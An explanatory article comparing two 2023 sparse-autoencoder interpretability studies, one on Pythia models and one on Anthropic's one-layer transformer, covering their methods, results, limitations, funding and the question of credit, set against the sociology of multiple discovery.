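| Feature | GPT-4's description, abridged | Score |
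|---|---|---|
| 0 | parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| 1 | actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| 2 | the letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| 3 | the number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| 4 | legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is about 0.31. Feature 1 scored slightly below zero because the activations that GPT-3.5 guessed from its description tended to be high where the real ones were low. A description can score well by listing two meanings, and the highest-scoring one, for feature 3, names several unrelated things, which makes the feature sound polysemantic.

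A poor description can also cause a low score. One MLP feature in the July experiment scored 0.38 with a description that mentioned only the dollar sign. The feature also responded to the pound and euro signs, and in one passage the pound sign activated it most. A description that covered currency symbols in general would probably have scored better.

The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, the fifth of six, the learned features scored about the same as those from ICA, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Sparse autoencoders may work less well there, but Cunningham and colleagues also suspected that the scoring method was partly responsible. Later features build on earlier ones and may be more complex, and they are often best explained by what they make the model predict. The method gave GPT-4 only the text that activated a feature, and GPT-4 did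 poorly on patterns that depended on the next or previous token.

The researchers also checked whether the comparison was unfair to the other methods. When they used only random passages instead of the usual mixture, all the scores fell considerably, but the learned features still scored higher than the others, especially in the early layers.

The learned offset may also have made the comparison unfair. In practice it was always negative, so it acted as a threshold, whereas a PCA direction counts as active for half of the space. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reran PCA and ICA, limiting the number of directions active at once to the average number of active features in a sparse dictionary. They found that the offset accounted for at most a small part of the gap.

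When a dictionary had fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions, its features were about as interpretable as those of larger dictionaries. The interpretability scores alone therefore cannot establish superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The argument for a large dictionary is that it reconstructs the activations more accurately with features that are just as easy to interpret.

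ICA was the best of the alternatives. The researchers' explanation was that interference from many other features adds up to something close to a normal distribution, so a direction that represents a real feature should stand out by having rare, very large activations. ICA searches for roughly this kind of direction. Across the residual-stream dictionaries, features with more lopsided or heavier-tailed activations tended to score higher, but the correlations were weak, at around 0.2.

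In July, the residual stream's own coordinates had scored well above random directions, but in September they scored no better than random directions. The reason is unclear, but it may be partly that the researchers now replaced negative activations with zero for both of these baselines.

### Swapping features between two sentences

The second experiment tested whether the features affect the model's predictions. It used indirect object identification, a task that other researchers had already studied in GPT-2. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues wrote a second version of each sentence with a different answer, such as one with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then edited the model's activations on the Bob sentence to make its prediction match the one for the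 Vanessa sentence.

They first ran the model on the Vanessa sentence and recorded the coefficient of every feature at every token in one layer. Then they ran it on the Bob sentence as far as the same layer, changed the activation at each token, and let the model finish:

**x′** = **x** + Σ (*c̄*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)**f**ⱼ

Here **x** is the activation on the Bob sentence, *c*ⱼ is the coefficient of feature *j* there, and *c̄*ⱼ is its coefficient at the same position in the Vanessa sentence. The sum covers only the features chosen for swapping. If a feature has a coefficient of 1 in the Bob sentence and 3 in the Vanessa sentence, the edit adds twice that feature's direction.

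The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measured how close the result came:

*D* = Σ *p*ₜ log(*p*ₜ/*q*ₜ)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Here *p*ₜ is the edited model's probability for token *t*, and *q*ₜ is the probability the model gave *t* on the Vanessa sentence. If the two sets of predictions are identical, *D* is zero.

The researchers chose which features to swap using an existing algorithm, Automated Circuit Discovery, and treated each feature as contributing separately to the divergence. The algorithm used 50 example sentences to order the features so that each further swap usually brought the prediction closer to the target. The researchers then swapped the first feature, the first two, and so on. They ran the selection separately for PCA so that it also had its own best order.

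In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, roughly halfway through the model, reaching a given divergence took fewer swaps with the learned features than with PCA, and the total change to the activations was smaller. A dictionary trained with α at zero did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity. The dictionaries were trained on only about 7 million activations from general web text, not specifically for this task.

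PCA still wins if the aim is to copy the target prediction exactly. A full set of principal components can rebuild any activation perfectly, so swapping all of them turns **x** into the activation from the Vanessa sentence, and the divergence falls to zero. Swapping every feature of a sparse autoencoder gives

**x′** = **x̂**(Vanessa) + [**x** − **x̂**(Bob)]

where **x̂** is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The part of the Bob activation that the autoencoder could not rebuild stays in place, and the corresponding part of the Vanessa activation is missing. The divergence therefore levels off above zero, and it levels off higher for dictionaries with a larger sparsity penalty, because they rebuild activations less accurately.

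This result is better evidence that the model uses the features than the scores are, but it is narrow. Cunningham and colleagues tested six layers of Pythia-410M on one task. They expected the result to hold for similar tasks but did not test this. They compared their features with PCA and with their own non-sparse dictionary, but not with ICA, which had the best results among the alternatives in the scoring experiment.

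### An apostrophe feature and a closing parenthesis

The researchers also examined a few features by hand. To find one for apostrophes, they gave the model a sentence containing "don't" and looked for the features that responded most strongly to the apostrophe. The strongest feature drew mainly on a single unusual coordinate of the residual stream. The second strongest responded to apostrophes after the letter O, as in "O'Brien" and "O'clock". They chose the third strongest for closer study.

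This feature activated mostly on apostrophes, especially at high strengths, and its weaker activations included other punctuation marks. When the researchers subtracted just enough of the feature from the residual stream to switch it off, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than that of any other token. This makes sense for a feature that detects apostrophes in words like "let's". About 12,000 other tokens also became at least slightly less likely.

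For comparison, they looked for the residual-stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes. Apostrophes made up a large share of its strongest activations but very little of its middle and lower range, so it also carried other information. The learned feature drew on this coordinate but gave more weight to nine others, none of which had apostrophes among their strongest activations. Looking at coordinates one at a time would therefore have missed most of what the feature combines.

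Separate features responded to the apostrophes in phrases like "I'll" and in words like "don't". Others responded to "if" in computer code or "dis" at the start of words such as "disclosed". These examples show that some features are close to monosemantic, but they are easy cases. The researchers counted which tokens activate a feature, and this method works only for features that respond to a small set of tokens.

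The last case study was a feature in the final layer of Pythia-70M that is active inside parentheses and makes the model predict a closing one. When the researchers converted the feature's direction directly into token scores, variants of the closing parenthesis scored highest. To find out what activates the feature, they took 20 passages in which it reached at least half of its maximum strength. They reran the model on these passages with one feature of the previous layer switched off at a time, and ranked the earlier features by how much the parenthesis feature weakened. They could then repeat the procedure on the most important earlier features to build a tree of causes reaching back through the model. They interpreted the earlier features as detecting what comes before a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and phrases.

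Many features in the tree had close counterparts in neighbouring layers that pointed in similar directions, as expected in a residual stream. Parts of the tree therefore probably show the model carrying information forward rather than computing anything new. The example still supports the researchers' suspicion about the scores, because the meaning of this final-layer feature was clear from its output.

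The researchers had also tried a shortcut to avoid rerunning the model. They passed features from layer 4 through the weights of the next MLP layer and checked whether the results resembled features in layer 5. They found no meaningful connections, and suspected that a feature on its own was too unlike the activations the MLP layer normally receives.

### What the dictionaries missed

The autoencoders lost a good deal of information. When the researchers replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The average prediction loss rose by ln 40 − ln 25, or about 0.47, from about 3.2, which is a large increase for replacing the activations at a single layer. The features may be easy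 to interpret partly because the parts of the activations that are hard to interpret remain in the reconstruction error, which the interpretability scores could not detect.

Cunningham and colleagues proposed trying other autoencoder designs and training the autoencoder to preserve the model's output instead of only its activations. They also considered using the model's weights or the features in neighbouring layers to guide training.

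The method failed more clearly on the MLP layers. It still found many features that were more interpretable than neurons, but many others died, except in the earliest layers. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score. That left fewer usable features than neurons, which defeats the purpose of a method meant to recover features from superposition.

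Many MLP features died even with α at zero, so the sparsity penalty was not the only cause. The researchers attributed this to the MLP layer's non-linear function, which leaves much of the activation space empty, so a feature can easily get stuck pointing at a region with almost no activations. Using separate matrices to detect features and to reconstruct activations from them kept more features alive. The team planned to restart dead features during training but had not yet done so. Two other researchers, working with the same weights, later released sparse autoencoders for the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, along with the training code, in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*.

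### The team, its money and its tools

The team had no large laboratory behind it, but most of its members listed an affiliation. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs, who contributed equally, all listed EleutherAI. Cunningham also listed MATS, the training programme behind the July work, and Ewart the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Lee Sharkey had moved from Conjecture to Apollo Research, and Robert Huben listed no institution. EleutherAI includes the paper among its publications. The team presented it at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023. It appeared at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2024, with Huben as first author.

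Most of the money came from charitable funders. Open Philanthropy gave Huben a grant, and AI Safety Support funded the MATS programme that helped Cunningham. Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, had a stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks from AI and other large-scale threats. According to the fund's grant report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the stipend was $40,000 every six months for two years, and the fund also supported Cunningham. The stated purpose of Riggs's grant was to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, but the grant allowed a change of direction.

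The funders' circle disagreed about how important the result was. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote that part of the report and is not a specialist, counted the work on sparse autoencoders, by independent researchers and by Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field, unnamed in the report, objected that the independent result was not conclusive, while Anthropic's gave other researchers enough reason to build on it. The perplexity figure and the declining scores in later layers partly support this objection. In the independent result's favor, the sentence-swapping experiment went beyond the scores by testing what the features do inside a 24-layer model.

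CoreWeave provided the computing through EleutherAI and, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, also funded that group, along with Stability AI, Hugging Face and others. The team therefore got both the open weights and the processors through a non-profit with corporate backers. The project needed little computing by industry standards. Cunningham and colleagues said their method took orders of magnitude less than training the original models had.

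They also depended on OpenAI, whose programme for outside researchers gave them free credits for the automated scoring. Five members of OpenAI's automated interpretability team discussed experiment design with them. The main comparison used two closed models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI's own researchers had used for the same step. The sentence-swapping experiment and the case studies required only Pythia.

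This dependence soon weakened. By July 2024, *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (kh4dien, 2024) had reported that open models could write and score feature descriptions reasonably well, though somewhat worse than closed models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

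## Anthropic's October 2023 result on a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues published their result 19 days after the Pythia paper. They studied a one-layer transformer that they had trained for the purpose on the Pile, the public text that EleutherAI had used for Pythia. They chose the Pile over Anthropic's internal data to make the work easier to reproduce. The model's residual stream has 128 dimensions and its MLP layer has 512 neurons, so it is much smaller than even Pythia-70M.

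A single layer had several advantages. A small model probably has fewer features, so a small dictionary might cover most of them. It was also practical to train the model on 100 billion tokens, far more than it needed, which the team hoped would make its features cleaner. And because almost nothing non-linear happens between the MLP layer and the output, the team could easily calculate how each feature changes the model's predictions. But this near-linearity also makes such a model especially likely to represent features as directions, which deeper models might not do. The outside researchers' results on deeper models gave the team some reassurance.

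### Why the team gave up on models without superposition

Anthropic's researchers had thought a model without superposition would be useful for research even if it performed worse than an ordinary one. Brian Chen, a member of the team, trained models whose neurons typically fired one at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

The earlier example of one neuron and four mutually exclusive features shows why. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when it fires, and the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases, the model can at best give each of the three remaining tokens a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3. The average is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens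 are always possible, whether it fires or not, so the loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69. In a larger model where only one neuron fires at a time, the same reasoning applies within the cases where a given neuron fires.

The result depends on the type of loss. With the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, both arrangements have the same average loss, 0.5. Adam Jermyn's earlier toy networks, some of which became monosemantic with no loss of performance, used squared error. Language models are trained with a different loss, which is why the team concluded that no change of architecture would make them fully monosemantic. Because sparse autoencoders use squared error, their training does not push them in the same way to merge features.

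### Training on eight billion activations

The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, or 1 to 256 per neuron, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. That autoencoder has about 4.2 million weights, 32 times as many as the MLP layer it was meant to explain. It learned from 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used for any of their autoencoders. The team never repeated an activation during training, and they found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

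Bricken and colleagues worked on the MLP layer, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had worked mainly on the residual stream. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* lists this as a primary difference between the projects. Cunningham and colleagues had struggled with dead features in MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues restarted dead features during training, a method called resampling. At four points in the first 100,000 of a million training steps, they looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then tested the autoencoder on 819,200 activations and picked one to set the new direction of each dead feature, favouring those with the highest loss. They gave each restarted feature a weak encoder so that at first it would fire only slightly and disturb the other features little.

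Anthropic's team also used separate weights to detect features and to rebuild activations, which helps when two features have similar directions. Suppose **f**₁ = (1, 0) and **f**₂ = (0.8, 0.6). If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, an encoder with tied weights still measures 0.8 for the first. An encoder with separate weights can measure the first feature along (1, −4/3), which gives 1 for **f**₁ and 0 for **f**₂. In the trained autoencoder, the encoder directions of related features similarly tilted away from one another.

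The Anthropic team had no single measure of whether a dictionary was good. They tried to find the dictionary that described the data with the least total information, but this measure did not track how interpretable the features were. Instead, they relied on reading features by hand, measuring reconstruction error, running tests on toy data, and counting how many features were alive and how often each fired.

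### A feature for Arabic script

The team examined four features in detail. They respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data in ordinary letters and digits. These were deliberately easy cases, because a simple program can recognise each kind of text. For Arabic, the program calculated

log [*P*(text | Arabic script) / *P*(text)]

which is positive when the text is more likely in Arabic script than in the Pile as a whole.

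Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. That share rises from 25% at the lowest activations to 98% at activations above 5. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), gives three possible reasons for the errors at low activations. The program that identifies Arabic script may fail to count characters that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as spaces. The language model is not very capable, so a weak activation may also reflect its low confidence. Or the dictionary may be too small, so that features it lacks appear as weak activity in the ones it has.

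The feature also misses some Arabic text. In the examples the team looked at, it did not fire on the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature did.

To test the feature's effect, the team subtracted it from the activations. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. They then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model wrote Arabic script instead of continuing the sequence as it normally would. These tests are stronger evidence that the model uses the feature than the activation figures are, because the autoencoder learned only from the activations, not from the model's output.

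The feature was almost undetectable in individual neurons. The team checked the 20 passages that activated each neuron most and found only one Arabic passage across all the neurons. The feature's direction gives substantial weight to 27 neurons. The neuron that tracks the feature best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which makes sense under superposition because different languages rarely appear together.

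The other three features gave similar results:

| Feature | Correlation with the program's score | Correlation with the closest feature in a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The base64 score is probably low mostly because the program also counts hexadecimal numbers as base64, while the dictionary has a separate feature for them.

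Features can also trigger one another through the text the model writes. One feature fires on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, and another fires on underscores and makes capitals more likely, so together they produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Bricken and colleagues compared such groups to finite state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states, and found a larger group that produces HTML.

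### How the features compared with neurons

To find out whether ordinary features were as clear as these, the team first set aside 168 dead features and 292 that fired on less than one token in a million. Jermyn then rated a random sample of the remaining features and of the neurons, without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 features and neurons. Each score, from 0 to 14, reflected his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the effect on predictions. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he could not even guess what the typical neuron represented. All the scores came from this one rater, who was also an author of the paper.

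The automated ratings covered far more features. Claude 2 wrote a description of each feature from up to 49 short passages, then used it to predict the feature's activations on 60 others (540 tokens in all). This tested the full range of activations, whereas OpenAI's original method tested mainly the strongest. This matters because a polysemantic neuron often looks monosemantic in the passages that activate it most. Features again scored clearly higher than neurons.

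In another test, Claude used the description to judge which tokens a feature makes more likely. Half of the tokens were among those the feature promoted most, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The size of the advantage depends on how the examples are weighted. When the team weighted them by how often they occur in real text, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Most features are inactive on almost every token, so even an occasionally wrong description produces more false positives than correct predictions. The ratings therefore show that the descriptions fit text on which a feature fires, but not that someone could use them to reliably find that text in a large collection.

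### How much of the layer the features explain

Interpretable features would be of limited use if they captured only a small part of what the MLP layer does. To measure this, the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and calculated

share recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L* is the model's normal prediction loss, *L*ᵣ is its loss with the reconstruction, and *L*₀ is its loss with the layer's activations set to zero. The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79%, meaning that using the reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as setting the activations to zero. A dictionary of 131,072 features with the same sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

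The 79% and 94.5% figures include the contribution of features that nobody could interpret, and of weak activations that may not fit a feature's description, so they don't measure how much of the layer people understood. Setting the activations to zero may also damage the model unusually badly, which would make any replacement look good by comparison. In informal experiments, the team found that a new transformer with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages.

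A stricter test would replace the activations with ones predicted from the written descriptions alone. The team estimated that doing this for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one 4,096-token passage, and did not attempt it.

### A second model and a shuffled one

The team trained a second transformer with the same data and design but a different random starting point. They matched each feature in the first model to the feature in the second with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. This makes it less likely that the features are accidents of one training run, though the two models differed only in their random starting point. Bricken and colleagues also found features similar to some that other researchers had reported in different models, including a German feature that Logan Riggs had found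 in Pythia's residual stream.

Features that fire on the same tokens can have different measured effects. The activations of one pair had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both features fire on abbreviations of journal names in citations and predict the full stop that follows. Their effects differ on thousands of other tokens, but those tokens are so unlikely in that position that the differences hardly matter.

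Both models had learned from the same text, so similar features might reflect patterns in the text and reveal little about the models. As a control, the team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the first model and trained an autoencoder on the result. The shuffling destroyed what the model had learned but kept the same set of individual weights.

In the automated test of activations, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", wherever it appeared, which made them trivial to describe and predict. Among features that responded to more than one token, the real model's scored higher, while the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. Jermyn's ratings also favoured the real model. Claude did no better than chance at judging which tokens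 the shuffled model's features promoted.

The control supports the claim that training creates features beyond those already present in the text. But it also shows that a high automated score does not prove that a model learned anything, so the tests of how features affect the output matter more. In 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* examined the same problem.

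### Feature splitting

Conjecture's researchers had looked for the correct number of features. Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly divide features into more specific ones, and they called this feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three base64 features, one fired mainly on letters, another fired mainly on single digits, and the third fired on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The first two predicted much the same tokens, except that the digit feature made another digit less likely. A single digit is in fact rarely followed by another, because neighbouring digits in the Pile are joined into one token before the text reaches the model. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to a string that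 decodes to six spaces.

Splitting also explained some features that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries contained features that fired on every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. These features seemed unnecessary in the MLP layer, since the model could predict what usually follows a token without that layer. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature split into many features that fired in different contexts and predicted different continuations. One large dictionary had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Another such feature, for "the" in writing about machine learning, predicted words such as "dataset" and "classifier".

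The model itself may not have a separate feature for "the" in each subject. It might instead combine one feature for "the" with another for the subject, and the sparsity penalty could still lead the autoencoder to learn a single combined feature. Suppose the two features' directions are at right angles and each is present at strength 1. Using both adds 2 to the sum of coefficients, while one feature pointing along their combined direction adds only √2, or about 1.41. Bricken and colleagues thought the model probably did use combined features to some extent, because these allow sharper predictions than adding the usual effects of "the" and of the subject.

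The Anthropic team suggested that there might be an ideal set of features, with similar ones in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary gives a coarser summary of it. Finding the exact number of features would then matter less. There may also be no such number, because some features might vary continuously along a curve or surface instead of being separate directions. Either possibility differs from the toy models, whose features spread out roughly evenly. New and rarer features were still appearing in even the largest dictionaries, so the team had not found all the features in a layer of only 512 neurons.

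### Neel Nanda's replication

Anthropic published the paper with a replication by Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher, who described it further in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. He used an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, trained on web text and Python code. His autoencoder had a dictionary of 16,384 features, and training it on 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one A6000, a workstation graphics processor. He released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and his code.

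The main results held up. Six of the first eight features he examined, excluding very rare ones, seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines, and another fired on phrases like "and I" and predicted that "'ll" would follow. About 92% of the features drew on many neurons, which supports the claim that examining single neurons would miss them. The direction used to detect a feature and the one used to rebuild activations had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, which supports using separate weights for the two.

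Nanda's reconstruction recovered 92% of the loss by Anthropic's measure. He found that replacing every activation with the layer's average, which contains no information about the text, recovered 25%. If that 25% is the baseline instead of zero, his 92% becomes about 89%.

Nanda also noticed that training an autoencoder on MLP activations wastes capacity. His model's MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on the rest of the model, but the autoencoder still has to reconstruct them. Anthropic's model has the same proportion. Nanda suggested training on the layer's output instead.

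About 60% of Nanda's features formed a cluster that he could not interpret, each firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of them used nearly the same direction to detect their input but unrelated directions to rebuild activations. On one passage, 95% of them fired together. A second autoencoder with a different random starting point found the same direction, so Nanda guessed that it reflected something real in the language model. When he prevented the autoencoder from using that direction, the rare features came to share a new one. Removing the rare features lowered the share of loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

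A commenter on his post suggested that these features were on their way to becoming dead. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so the rarer it becomes, the more slowly it dies. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) gave a similar explanation and also explained why the features shared a direction. Some neurons are only weakly active on all text, so their values are nearly constant after the autoencoder subtracts its learned bias. If such a value is always about 0.1, a weight of −5 lowers the encoder's measurement by 0.5 on every token, just as a negative offset would. When a feature represents nothing useful, training keeps pushing it to fire less, and all such features end up relying on these same neurons. The cluster was therefore probably a by-product of the sparsity penalty, not a hidden feature of the model.

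### The forecast about scale

Anthropic's announcement of the result, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". The team made a similar forecast in the paper and thought that the engineering expertise of frontier laboratories would help. They also expected many features to be so rare that training an autoencoder might need a substantial part of the language model's training text. The team's unpublished preliminary results suggested that the method worked on somewhat larger models, and in 2024 Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet.

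The announcement presented more of the science as finished than the paper did. Bricken and colleagues did not know how the number of features per neuron, or the amount of data needed, would change with model size. They still had no systematic way to recognise a good feature. They also expected that even a complete list of features would leave unsolved the problem of getting from thousands of small facts about a model to an understanding of its overall behaviour.

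## How independent the two 2023 results were, and what inside access added

The two teams used nearly the same method, but on very different models and at very different scales.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both open | one that Anthropic trained for the study |
| Layers | 6 and 24 | 1 |
| Non-embedding parameters | 19 million and 300 million | about 200,000 |
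| Part of the model studied | mainly the residual stream | the MLP layer |
| Features per dimension or neuron | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Activations per autoencoder | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dead features | no treatment | restarted during training |
| Models used for automated scoring | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |
| Listed authors | 5 | 24 |

The parameter counts are estimates by Robert Huben of the Pythia team, and they leave out the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. His figure for Anthropic's model is easy to check. An ordinary one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons has four attention matrices of 128 × 128 weights and two MLP matrices of 128 × 512, for a total of 196,608 weights. The smaller Pythia model used by the outside researchers is nearly 100 times as large, and the larger one about 1,500 times. Anthropic's team put its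 resources into the autoencoders rather than a larger language model.

The difference in staff is smaller than the difference in author counts. Bricken and colleagues mark five of their 24 authors as core contributors, as many as the whole Pythia team. Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton did most of the work on the autoencoder algorithms. Others built infrastructure, designed a web interface for browsing features, or helped with labelling. Colleagues from elsewhere in the company also joined a "Feature Party" to explore the features in the dictionaries, and few outside teams could get this much help.

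### Contact between the teams

Bricken was in touch with the outside researchers before he joined Anthropic in January 2023. Conjecture's researchers thanked him for comments on their December 2022 report, so he probably read it in draft. According to his CV, he was a Harvard doctoral student at the time and spent September 2022 to January 2023 as a visiting researcher at Berkeley, where he worked with Bruno Olshausen, one of the founders of sparse coding.

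Conjecture's researchers had also tested an idea of Bricken's on their synthetic data. In work that later became part of his thesis, Bricken and three co-authors, including Olshausen, had found that adding random noise to a network's training inputs makes it use fewer neurons at a time. Autoencoders trained with noise also recovered the true features, but usually slightly less accurately than those trained with a sparsity penalty, and only within a narrow range of noise levels, so the researchers kept the penalty.

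Tristan Hume, who led an early version of Anthropic's dictionary learning project, commented under the published report that his team was also training autoencoders to find sparse features. The team had tried them on synthetic data simpler than Conjecture's, with equally common and uncorrelated features, and on small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. It had not looked at any of Conjecture's three tests for the right settings and, like Conjecture, had found no clear sign of which settings were right on real data. One of the report's authors replied with two suggestions for choosing an autoencoder's starting weights.

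This public exchange gave each side some useful technical detail. In June 2023, Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham announced that they had reproduced Conjecture's toy experiments and mentioned that Bricken had also done so at Anthropic. Riggs and Cunningham, who later co-wrote the Pythia paper, therefore knew by then that someone at Anthropic was testing the method.

Later that year, members of each team commented on the other's paper before it was final. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Adam Jermyn for feedback on earlier versions. Jermyn was an independent researcher in 2022, but by October 2023 he was one of Anthropic's five core contributors. Bricken and colleagues thanked Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Huben and Riggs (under the name Logan Smith) for detailed comments. That is every author of the Pythia paper except Lee Sharkey. Both teams also thanked Steven Bills, Daniel Mossing and William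 Saunders, whom the Pythia paper lists as members of OpenAI's automated interpretability team.

These acknowledgements include no dates and few details, so Jermyn might have suggested an experiment or only corrected some wording. Conjecture's researchers had also talked to a couple of other people working on the problem but did not name them.

Insiders and outsiders also overlapped in other ways. Neel Nanda, who replicated Anthropic's result from outside, had been the second author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, alongside several people who later worked on the October paper. People also moved between the groups, as Bricken and Jermyn had done. By January 2025, Cunningham, the first author of the Pythia paper, was co-authoring notes on dictionary learning published by Anthropic's interpretability team.

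### How each side assigns credit

Bricken and colleagues describe the Pythia work as a parallel investigation motivated by *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also write that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit" for focusing on dictionary learning and especially on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic was exploring as one of several approaches. They mistakenly describe the language model in the December 2022 report as a one-layer transformer. It had six layers, but Conjecture's researchers trained each autoencoder on a single layer, which may explain the error.

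The report clearly influenced the Pythia paper. Cunningham and colleagues say it motivated their work, and Sharkey, the report's first author, supervised the project.

The report's influence on Anthropic is harder to judge. Three days after Anthropic's paper appeared, Huben wrote that both teams had followed the report's lead, but that he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues say only that their approach is similar to Sharkey's. Bricken was the first on their team to implement sparse autoencoders for dictionary learning and to argue for them. He had commented on the report before he joined, so he could have brought the idea with him. But he had also been studying sparse coding with Olshausen, and Hume's comment reads as though Anthropic had come to autoencoders separately. The report probably strengthened an existing interest.

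At least one of Conjecture's tools, a measure called mean max cosine similarity, did appear in Anthropic's paper. Hume had told Conjecture that his team used a different measure of how well an autoencoder recovers known features, but by October 2023 Bricken and colleagues listed Conjecture's measure among the existing ways to compare sets of features.

Huben also believed that each team was pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work. If so, the surprise must have come well before the papers, given Hume's public comment and the mention of Bricken in June.

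Sharkey estimated that the report saved Anthropic 0.1 to 4 months. Even at the upper end, Anthropic would have had its result by about February 2024 without it. His estimate is only a guess, but authors have little reason to understate their own influence. In the same review under Conjecture's post, he called the two 2023 papers "parallel works" and thought they partly justified Conjecture's then policy of publishing rough results quickly, which some people had criticised.

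Another reviewer of the post mixed up the order of the papers. Sharkey objected that, given the timing, neither the post nor the Pythia paper could reasonably count as a reproduction of Anthropic's results, and the reviewer apologised and rewrote the review. This is a small example of how the better-known group can end up with more of the credit for shared work.

### Multiple discovery and following a published lead

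Sociologists of science use the term "multiple discovery" for cases in which several people make the same discovery. The idea is most closely associated with Robert K. Merton, who had in mind discoveries by scientists without access to one another's work, according to the University of Turku blog *Classics in Historiography of Science*. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death until others made them again. Merton concluded that individual genius could not explain such discoveries. He also proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

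Merton (1963) observed that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the fact of multiple discovery itself, and cited earlier work by Alfred Kroeber and by W. F. Ogburn and D. S. Thomas. Ogburn and Thomas had compiled nearly 150 examples in 1922. According to Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, such lists are meant to show that once a discovery is close to existing knowledge, several people are likely to make it at about the same time.

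Merton's model of multiple discovery uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events occur. If a possible discovery has one discoverer on average, the model predicts that 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. Among discoveries that somebody makes, about 42% would have more than one discoverer.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiple discoveries, counting papers as the same discovery if each had displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. It supports Merton's view that discoveries depend more on historical context than on individual genius. But it found that the number of discoverers per discovery follows a long-tailed distribution instead of a Poisson one, with very many discoverers in some cases. One possible reason is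 that discoverers are not independent, since a promising publication can lead many people to pursue the same idea at once. Citations alone cannot show whether two teams had read the same draft or talked to each other.

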